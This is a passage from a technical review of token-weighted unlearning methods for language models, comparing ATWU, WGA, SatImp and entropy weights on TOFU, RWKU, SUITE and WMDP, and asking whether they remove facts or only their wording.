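Papers on token weighting usually mention damage to the retain set as a reason to be selective. Yüce and colleagues also use it to define which tokens to select. Let R(θ) be the total retain loss of a model with parameters θ, and R* its lowest possible value. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the forget loss of token i, and ℓ_min the lowest value that any token's forget loss can take. The retain conflict of a set A of tokens is

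κ(A) = min over θ of [R(θ) − R* + Σ_{i in A} (ℓᵢ(θ) − ℓ_min)]

R(θ) − R* is the damage to the retain set, and the sum measures how far the tokens in A are from being fully suppressed. κ(A) is zero if some model can suppress all of them and still fit the retain set as well as possible. Adding a token to A never reduces κ(A).

This definition requires a forget loss with a lower bound. The loss in plain gradient ascent has no lower bound, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Yüce and colleagues therefore use p^β log p, which reaches its minimum of −1/(eβ) at p = e^(−1/β).

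Their separation assumption is that the tokens of the forget set divide into a forget-specific set F and a structural set S such that, for some ε ≥ 0 and δ > 0,

κ(F) ≤ ε, and κ({i}) ≥ ε + δ for every token i in S

In words, some model can suppress all the forget-specific tokens together at little cost, but suppressing even one structural token costs more. Checking this directly would take a full optimisation of the model for every token. The recovery theorem avoids that by choosing the model and the tokens together. It minimises

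R(θ) + Σᵢ zᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where each zᵢ is 0 or 1 and exactly a fraction ρ of them are 1. If ρ is at most the true fraction of forget-specific tokens, every global minimum selects only tokens from F. If ρ equals that fraction, it selects all of F.

Every allowed selection contains the same number of tokens, so the lowest achievable loss for a selection A is a constant plus κ(A). A selection entirely within F has a conflict of at most ε, because removing tokens from F can't raise κ. A selection that includes a structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ, so it can't minimize the loss.

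The assumption is harder to accept than the proof, because the minimum in κ ranges over all possible models, including those that treat one sentence as an exception. The retain set contains no answers about Aysha Al-Hashim, so a sufficiently flexible model could avoid "of" in the answer about her and use it normally everywhere else, which would make the conflict of "of" close to zero. In practice, unlearning takes a limited number of steps from an existing model, and changing how the model predicts "of" in one answer also affects other texts, but κ does not depend on where training starts or how long it runs.

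The definition also doesn't separate facts from wording. A model can replace "predominantly" with "mostly" in this answer without hurting performance on the retain set, so "predominantly" would belong to F. The theorem recovers the tokens that a model can suppress harmlessly, and some of these may contain no information about the author.

### How ATWU learns the scores

Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning, or ATWU, is the practical method that Yüce and colleagues derive from this theory. Instead of a separate choice for every token, it computes a score between 0 and 1:

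zᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the model's hidden vector at token i, σ is the logistic function, and w is a learned vector that all tokens share. Because w starts at zero, every token begins with a score of 0.5. One penalty pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near ρ, a value the user has to guess.

Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. The scores stay fixed while the model trains on the weighted forget loss and the retain loss.
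2. The model stays fixed while w trains on the weighted forget loss and the two penalties.

The scorer changes what the model trains on, and training the model changes the hidden vectors that the scorer uses to compute its scores. Updating the two separately reduces this feedback, and Yüce and colleagues report that it works better than updating them jointly.

The retain loss doesn't contain w, so it affects the scorer only through the model. The derivative with respect to zᵢ is ℓᵢ in the form of the loss that the theorem covers. The scorer therefore raises the weight of tokens with the lowest forget loss, within the limit set by ρ. These should include tokens that the model has suppressed and that training on the retain set has not restored. This reading of the equations would explain how a scorer without labels can learn to avoid structural tokens.

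The loss in the actual experiments is slightly different, because it also puts the score into the exponent:

zᵢ p^(β zᵢ) log p

The theorem doesn't cover this form, and the β of 7 used on TOFU is puzzling. It puts the minimum at a confidence of e^(−1/7), or about 0.87, for a token with a score of 1. Taken literally, the loss would stop suppressing the token while it was still the model's most likely choice. The minimum falls at a lower confidence for tokens with lower scores (about 0.49 for a score of 0.2). The code may instead treat the power of p as a constant, as WGA does, in which case there is no minimum.

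With Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% split, ATWU reduced extraction strength from 0.979 to 0.033 on the forget set, but only from 0.992 to 0.973 on the retain set. Gradient Difference reduced it to 0.096 on the forget set and 0.838 on the retain set. ATWU also had the best combined score in the judge-based evaluation of that model.

ATWU's lead in extraction strength was small with Llama-3.2-1B. It scored 0.035 on the forget set and 0.753 on the retain set, compared with 0.043 and 0.747 for SatImp, which multiplies a saturation weight by an importance weight based on 1 − p. ATWU's gains were weaker on the smallest splits, and Yüce and colleagues suggest that the scorer may have too few answers to learn from there.

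They also applied the learned scorer to two questions about real people who were not in the forget set. It gave high scores to "Michael", "Phelps" and "swimming" in one answer and to the names of the Obamas' dogs in the other. They take this as evidence that the scorer has learned a transferable signal and not just memorised names. But since these people were not in the forget set, the scorer may simply be scoring words highly when they answer a TOFU-style question. That would be useful when every text has that format, but it would not identify what is specific to the forget set.

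### How well the scores match human and machine labels

Yüce and colleagues compared several methods' scores with the fact words that Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT pick. They ranked the tokens within each TOFU answer and computed the AUC. The table shows their results alongside those Koh and colleagues obtained with the manual labels and with the automatically extracted phrases.

| Score | ChatGPT labels | Manual labels | Extracted phrases |
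|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation (WGA) | 0.33 | chance or below | 0.46 |
| Two-model difference, low-probability mask | 0.54–0.63 | – | – |
| Importance (1 − p) | 0.67–0.68 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Entropy | 0.67–0.68 | at least 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Nouns | 0.67–0.68 | – | 0.62 |
| ATWU | 0.75 | – | – |

Saturation and importance scores both measure the model's confidence in a token. Saturation rises with confidence and importance falls, so the two rank tokens in exactly opposite orders and their AUCs must add up to 1. Saturation weighting alone gives more weight to tokens that don't carry the fact, because it is designed to stop pushing down tokens that are already unlikely.

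The measure also penalises masks, because it treats all the tokens a mask selects as tied. SeUL's low-probability mask uses the same confidences as the importance weight but discards their order, which may be why it scores lower.

ATWU's 0.75 is clearly the best result with these labels, and it varied less between answers than the others (a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.17 for saturation). It still misorders about one pair in four. The scorer's linear form doesn't seem to be the limit, since Yüce and colleagues found that the same architecture could recover the labels when trained on them directly. They did not include TokenUnlearn's score, so the suspicion that the score favours repeated names remains untested.

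Entropy and importance perform equally well with ChatGPT's labels, but entropy leads by at least 0.06 with the manual ones. The difference in labels probably explains much of this. ChatGPT was instructed to label only direct answers, whereas the manual labels also cover many wording tokens. These tokens often have high entropy, so labelling them as facts improves entropy's result. With the extracted phrases, entropy's lead shrinks to 0.04.

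Koh and colleagues conclude that entropy remains the best score even with the extracted phrases, but this depends on leaving the noun mask out of the ranking. They report that the mask selects 58.4% of the fact tokens and 33.7% of the others. For a yes/no score, the AUC is

(1 + 0.584 − 0.337) / 2 ≈ 0.62

which is higher than entropy's 0.58.

The temperature may also contribute to the disagreement. Yüce and colleagues tuned the temperature for entropy weights and chose 0.16 for the 1B model, about a tenth of the value that Koh and colleagues used. Such a low temperature can reverse the ranking of tokens by entropy. Suppose the model gives the actual token a probability of 0.70. At a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.61 if a single rival has the remaining 0.30, and 1.30 if ten rivals have 0.03 each. At 0.16, the entropy is about 0.03 with the single rival and practically zero with the ten.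 If Yüce and colleagues used that setting for the label comparison, their entropy score favoured words with one close substitute, such as "predominantly", over facts with many alternatives.

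## Whether reweighting removes the fact or only its wording

A method can correctly identify every fact token and still leave the fact in the model. For example, after unlearning the answer about Aysha Al-Hashim's genre, a model may stop ending that answer with "Love Inspired" but still name the genre when asked a reworded question.

### The argument for selecting tokens

The argument for masks and weights has four steps:

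1. Wording tokens such as "predominantly" take up part of the update.
2. That part only teaches the model to avoid one phrasing.
3. A mask, or a small enough weight, removes that part.
4. What remains of the update therefore acts on the fact.

Wording tokens almost certainly take up part of the update, since any token that the model predicts with less than full confidence contributes to it. In the earlier example, "predominantly" had 43% of the summed logit coefficients, but the confidences were invented and the real share is unknown.

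The part of the update that comes from "predominantly" may mostly change the phrasing. Gradient ascent on that word raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so words like "mostly" gain the most. The model then writes that Aysha "mostly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired". The update may also weaken the genre fact slightly as a side effect, because the same layers process her name at both positions.

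Masking the wording tokens removes their terms from the loss but doesn't protect those tokens from the update. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the fact words, the loss on the other words in the forget answers still rose.

The conclusion that the rest of the update acts on the fact is the weakest step. Under an answer-span mask, the loss term for "Love" is

log p(Love | the question, "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of")

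Training lowers the probability of one token after one prefix, and several changes to the model would do that. The model could lose the link between Aysha and her genre, which is the goal. It could learn to end this one sentence differently. It could also become less likely to write "Love" anywhere, which would damage answers about other authors in the same genre. The forget loss is equally low in all three cases.

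### The prefix objection

The main objection to token selection is that the model may only learn to avoid the answer after the trained prefix and still give it in other contexts.

Masking can look successful even if it suppresses the fact only after the trained wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model opens its answer with the trained wording 80% of the time and with other words, such as "She mainly writes", the rest of the time. Masked training lowers the probability of "Love Inspired" from 0.95 to 0.01 after the trained wording but leaves it at 0.95 after the other opening. The model then reveals the genre in about 20% of its answers, down from 95%.

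Training on the whole answer also makes the trained wording less likely. If the model uses that wording only 20% of the time, it reveals the genre in 76% of its answers, because it usually answers in another wording, where training never suppressed the fact. With these numbers, the mask reduces the leak rate from 76% to 20%, although neither run removed the fact.

Suppression may well spread further than this, because the gradient for "Love" also changes how the model processes "Aysha" and "genre" earlier in the text, and other wordings of the question contain the same words. Learning a fact from one wording lets a model answer at least some paraphrases, so unlearning it from one wording might also carry over to paraphrases.

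But even before unlearning, what the models have learned carries over only partly to paraphrased questions. The Llama-3.1-8B model that Yüce and colleagues used started with an extraction strength of 0.992 on TOFU's retain set, so it could recite almost every answer when given the original question. On paraphrased questions, a language model judge gave its replies an average of only 67.8 out of 100. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two figures were 0.737 and 43.0. A strict judge may explain some of the lost points, but these models' knowledge of the invented authors seems to depend on the wording of the question.

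The two possibilities lead to different expectations for other question forms:

| Form | Example | If the model has lost the fact | If it only avoids the answer after the trained prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | What kind of books is Aysha Al-Hashim known for? | It guesses or declines | It often says "Love Inspired", especially when it words its answer differently |
| Reversed | Which Bahraini author writes Love Inspired books? | It cannot name her | It names her |
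| Multiple choice | The same question with four genres, A to D | It is right about 25% of the time | It picks the correct letter |

A wrong answer after unlearning is informative only if the model could answer the question before. Language models often cannot reverse a fact learned in one direction, so reversed questions need to be tested on the original model first. Questions about other authors are also necessary, because a model that has become less likely to write "Love" anywhere could pass the paraphrase test without losing the fact.

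### What perfect labels add

The closest test of the argument is an ablation by Yüce and colleagues on TOFU's 10% split with Llama-3.2-1B. They treated the fact words that ChatGPT had picked for Zhou and colleagues as perfect labels, and combined them with either plain gradient ascent or a saturated loss, whose effect on a token shrinks as the token becomes unlikely.

The judge scored every model's replies to paraphrased questions. Judged forgetting is the percentage by which the worst-case score on the forget set fell, and retain damage is the percentage by which the average score on the retain set fell. The net score is judged forgetting minus retain damage, apart from rounding.

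The ablation does not include a run using plain gradient ascent without labels, so it is hard to tell from the ablation alone how much labels help. The appendix reports such a run as the ordinary Gradient Difference baseline for the same model and split. The table combines the ablation results and this baseline, with judged forgetting and retain damage in brackets.

| Token weights | Net score, plain gradient ascent | Net score, saturated loss |
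|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 (37.8, 13.0) | 41.5 (50.0, 8.5) |
| Perfect labels | 39.5 (47.4, 7.9) | 86.2 (90.2, 3.9) |
| ATWU's learned scores | 27.2 (31.0, 3.8) | 58.5 (61.9, 3.4) |

WGA is the run with the saturated loss and no labels. The full version of ATWU, which also puts the learned score into the exponent of the loss, reached 78.1.

Perfect labels add 14.7 points under plain gradient ascent and 44.7 under the saturated loss. The 14.7 points consist of 9.6 points of extra forgetting and 5.1 points of reduced damage. The worst-case judge score was 93.1 before unlearning and 57.9 after plain gradient ascent on whole answers. Plain gradient ascent with perfect labels still left it at about 49, so the model revealed roughly half of what it had before unlearning. With perfect labels and the saturated loss, the score was about 9.

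Yüce and colleagues emphasise that WGA, which selects no tokens, scored slightly higher than plain gradient ascent with perfect labels (41.5 against 39.5). They conclude that a loss that is hard to control can waste even perfect labels. That seems right, but the baseline from the appendix also shows that the labels help under both losses, and much more under WGA.

The drop from 46.6 with WGA to about 9 with labels is hard to explain if suppression works only after the trained prefix. The labelled run trained on only one wording of each question and answer, while the judge kept the worst result over several rewordings. The strictest form of the prefix objection therefore looks wrong for this model.

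A weaker form still holds, because the test paraphrases only the question, which is half of the prefix, and the model writes the answer itself. A model that has memorised "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of" may well begin with those words however the question is worded. The suppression would then work on the paraphrased question for the same reason that it works on the original. A tester could check this by starting the answer differently, for example with "She is best known for", and letting the model continue, but the protocol doesn't include such a test.

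Each result also comes from a single run. An earlier configuration of ATWU scored 66.6 on this model and split, more than 11 points below the final one, so a difference of a few points means little, but the gain of 44.7 is much larger. The appendix lists the tuned settings for most methods but not for the runs with perfect labels. If those runs used another method's settings, better tuning might raise either of their scores. The labels are only as good as ChatGPT's choices, which varied somewhat from one run to the next.

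The judge is probably a smaller problem. In a sample of 440 replies, it wrongly reported a leak 8 times and missed one 7 times. False alarms could add up when only the worst of several replies is kept, since one is enough to count against the model. But JensUn's worst-case score on this split was only 1.8, so false alarms can't have been common in its replies, many of which were repetitive.

### Exact recitation and judged answers

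Yüce and colleagues ran the same test on the other token-weighted methods. In the next table, the extraction gap is extraction strength on the retain set minus extraction strength on the forget set, so higher is better. The other columns are defined as before.

| Method | How it weights tokens | Extraction gap | Judged forgetting | Retain damage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | Equally | 0.550 | 37.8 | 13.0 | 24.8 |
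| SeUL | Low-probability mask | 0.574 | 42.6 | 6.9 | 35.6 |
| Selective Unlearning | Difference between two language models | 0.514 | 31.3 | 4.1 | 27.2 |
| Selective Unlearning | Difference between two n-gram models | 0.559 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 39.7 |
| Focused UNDIAL | Noun mask | 0.712 | 40.9 | 5.6 | 35.4 |
| Entropy weights | Entropy | 0.572 | 48.7 | 9.3 | 39.4 |
| WGA | Saturation | 0.696 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
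| SatImp | Saturation and importance | 0.704 | 64.7 | 4.1 | 60.7 |
| ATWU | Learned scores | 0.717 | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

Focused UNDIAL nearly matches ATWU on the extraction gap but has less than half of ATWU's net score. Its extraction strength on the forget set was 0.047, so the model could reproduce very little of the text verbatim, but the model kept about 59% of its original worst-case judge score.

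We would expect this pattern from the prefix objection. Focused UNDIAL trains each noun towards a low probability after the exact question and the exact preceding words, and extraction strength tests the model under those same conditions. The noun mask may also contribute, because it includes "author" and "genre", and a model that replaces "genre" with "category" fails the exact match even if it goes on to write "Love Inspired". Nobody has separated these explanations, but reading the model's replies to the original questions would help.

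Across the eight token-weighted runs, the extraction gap and the net score have a rank correlation of about 0.55, or 0.86 without focused UNDIAL. Exact recitation therefore predicts the net score tolerably well for methods built on gradient ascent, but poorly for a method with a different kind of loss. The team used the extraction gap to tune methods on TOFU because judging every trial would have cost too much, so some methods could have done better with settings chosen for judged answers.

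In the table, token identification also appears to matter less under plain gradient ascent. SeUL, entropy weights and both versions of Selective Unlearning use that loss here and score between 27.2 and 39.7. Perfect labels, at 39.5, fall within that range. ATWU's learned scores rank fact tokens better than entropy does, but with plain gradient ascent they reach only 27.2. They limit retain damage but produce less forgetting than no selection.

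### Why entropy weights lead in one comparison and not the other

In Koh and colleagues' experiments, entropy weights had the best average trade-off on Llama-3.2-1B and 3B. With the 1B model on TOFU's 10% split, entropy weights passed the forget-quality test, while SatImp failed with a p-value of about 0.001. The judged comparison also used a 1B Llama-3.2 model and the 10% split, but there SatImp scored 21 points higher than entropy weights.

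The two teams measure different things. TOFU's test scores how closely a model matches the retrained model, without having it write an answer. The retrained model still gives the fact tokens a moderate average probability. Entropy weights matched that average, so stopping there is correct by TOFU's standard.

The judge-based score instead keeps improving until no reply reveals the fact. Scoring the worst reply also penalizes occasional correct guesses. If each of ten independent replies had a 10% chance of containing the fact, at least one would contain it 65% of the time. Replies from one model are far from independent, so the effect should be smaller, but a model that guesses as well as a retrained one would still not score zero.

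The retrained model's score on the judged test would help here, but Yüce and colleagues don't report it. If its worst-case score were 20, ATWU's 14.5 would be slightly too low, and part of ATWU's lead over entropy weights would be excess suppression. But entropy weights left a worst-case score of 47.8, and a model seems unlikely to guess that many invented facts.

Tuning probably explains some of the rest. The search by Yüce and colleagues gave the entropy-weighted forget loss a weight of 0.033 and the retain loss a weight of 1.31, a ratio of about 1 to 40. For WGA, the forget loss had the larger weight, 1.16 against 0.79. Entropy weights are applied to plain gradient ascent, which has no built-in stopping point, so the search may have kept the forget loss small to avoid damage. The low temperature it selected also changes which tokens the entropy weights favour.

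Entropy weights and WGA differ by only 2.1 points in the judged comparison, too little to rank them on single runs. SatImp and ATWU, which combine a saturated loss with some form of token selection, are clearly ahead.

### Training on paragraphs and asking questions

TOFU's forget set already consists of questions and answers. RWKU is a harder test because the model trains on paragraphs about famous people and then answers questions, so the prefix before each fact changes completely.

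Yüce and colleagues added ATWU's scores to four existing losses and used them to make Phi-3-Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, unlearn ten people. Two of the losses were DPO, which trains the model to prefer a substitute answer to the original one, and SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original state.

| Loss | Judged forgetting, unweighted | Judged forgetting, with scores | Retain damage, unweighted | Retain damage, with scores |
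|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.3 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| NPO | 47.6 | 53.8 | 39.1 | 34.9 |
| SimNPO | 51.8 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 |
| Saturated gradient ascent | 78.0 | 81.4 | 26.1 | 22.7 |

The scores improved both measures for all four losses. For DPO and NPO, the team rescaled the weights to keep their total the same, so the gains are less likely to come from a weaker or stronger forget loss. Gains of 3 to 10 points are small for single runs, but improvement in all eight comparisons is hard to attribute to chance alone, even though the runs share a benchmark and a judge.

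These results suggest that token weights can improve forgetting even when the question form changes, but they are not necessary for it. Gradient Difference without weights reached 81.9, about the same as ATWU's 81.4. ATWU's only advantage over that baseline is lower retain damage, 22.7 instead of 36.7. Some of Gradient Difference's forgetting on the new question form may be general damage, since the model lost more than a third of its score on people it was supposed to remember.

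*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh et al., 2025), which introduced the worst-case protocol, reports that RWKU's original questions substantially overestimate forgetting. Adding paraphrases and putting retain questions in the context both recovered answers that the original questions had missed. The paper also compared training with and without paraphrased questions on a separate set of facts, and found broadly similar forgetting. This is evidence against a purely local effect, because if each prefix in the forget set suppressed the fact only for itself, adding more prefixes should have helped a lot.

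The result was less encouraging on the MUSE news articles, where Zhou and colleagues' token-selecting method left most of the questions answerable, with a score of 55. In the same experiments, NPO on the full text plus a retain loss lowered the question score further, to 45, and cut the recitation score to 0. Token selection didn't close the gap between reciting a text and answering questions about it, at least with the words that DistilBERT chose.

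### Reversed and indirect questions

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark for this problem. For each topic, it has 25 facts and three types of question. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reversed question gives the 73 seconds and asks for the shuttle. An indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 instead of naming Challenger. Each question comes in 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

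In one experiment, the team unlearned the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B using only direct questions. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that the model still revealed, followed by two measures of what it retained. Each fact accounts for 4 percentage points.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reversed | Other facts about the shuttle | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
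| Before unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 | 86 |
| Gradient Difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 64 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 | 85 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 84 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 88 |

NPO and RMU suppressed nearly all answers to direct questions but almost none to reversed ones. After RMU, which pushes a layer's activations on the forget texts in a random direction, most facts could also still be recovered through indirect questions. Yet on TOFU, RMU had the third-highest net score in the judged test with the 8B model (85.9, behind 91.7 for ATWU and 88.3 for JensUn), even though it selects no tokens. The models and facts differ between these results, but they show that a high score on paraphrased questions does not guarantee suppression on other forms of question.

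Gradient Difference and JensUn did reduce the reversed answers, but with both methods the model also lost every tested fact about the shuttle that was unrelated to the disaster. With Gradient Difference, the model's general-knowledge score also fell by 22 points. It is hard to say whether the methods removed the 25 facts or everything associated with the word "Challenger".

A correct answer to a reversed question is weaker evidence that the fact survives than a correct answer to a direct one. All 25 reversed questions have the same topic as their answer, and a model that can name only a few famous shuttle accidents can guess "Challenger" without retaining the 73 seconds.

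Adding reversed questions to the training data and broadening the retain set cut NPO's reversed answers from 92% to 0%, but RMU still revealed 96%. NPO's improvement is consistent with the prefix objection, since the model had now trained on the prefixes used in the test. It could also mean that the model learned to avoid the name. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the training data matter at least as much as the method. The two experiments included no method that masks or weights individual tokens, so they don't show whether a better choice of tokens could replace the extra questions.

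### Multiple-choice questions and other languages

Koh and colleagues' WMDP experiment comes closest to varying only the token weights while changing the question form. They trained on text, tested with multiple-choice questions, and compared runs matched on MMLU accuracy. Biology accuracy was about 3 points lower with entropy weights than with unweighted gradient ascent, and about 1 point higher with SatImp. Cybersecurity accuracy was 29.8% both with entropy weights and without weights.

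These differences are small, and general damage accounts for much of the forgetting. Guessing gives 25% on these four-option tests. Unweighted gradient ascent removed 47% of the model's advantage over guessing in biology and 49% of it on MMLU, so the model forgot biology no more than everything else. With entropy weights, the biology figure rose to 59% while MMLU stayed at 49%, so weighting made the forgetting somewhat more selective.

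Translating a sentence changes nearly every word of the prefix but keeps the fact. Sondej and Yang tested translations in their Paris experiment, where they took the loss only on the answer, which amounts to an answer-span mask. About half the effect carried over to languages whose sentence resembles the English one, but it carried over only weakly to Russian and Portuguese, even though the Portuguese answer is also "Paris". The masked update transferred better to Madrid, a different fact in the same English wording (84%), than to the same fact in another language. This is one simple fact in one small model, but the result contradicts the idea that a loss on the fact token acts mainly on the fact.

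Larger studies of whole-answer unlearning suggest that forgetting can spread to many languages without reaching its full strength there. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting from gradient ascent and NPO clearly transfers between languages, often more strongly when they share a family or script. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers 174 combinations of language and script, found that unlearning closed fewer than 20% of the alternative routes to a fact as completely as the route used in training.

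*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports large differences between task formats after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The differences were larger for methods that make the model less likely to attempt the task. Models trained with these methods sometimes refused questions unrelated to the forget set, which suggests that they had partly learned to refuse a task format.

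None of these tests can establish whether the information is still in the weights. A model may fail every form of the question and still recover the answers after brief fine-tuning, as happened with the harmful answers about animals in Sondej and colleagues' experiments.

No published study seems to change only the mask, meaning which tokens the loss covers, and then test the same facts in paraphrased, reversed and multiple-choice form. Such an experiment would need little beyond existing code. It would apply the same saturated loss to whole answers, to the fact words alone and to an equally large random set of words, adjusting the forget weight until all three runs did equal damage on the retain set. If the fact-word run beat the random one on paraphrased questions but not on reversed or multiple-choice ones, the benefit of the fact-word mask would be mainly in changing how the model words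 its answers.
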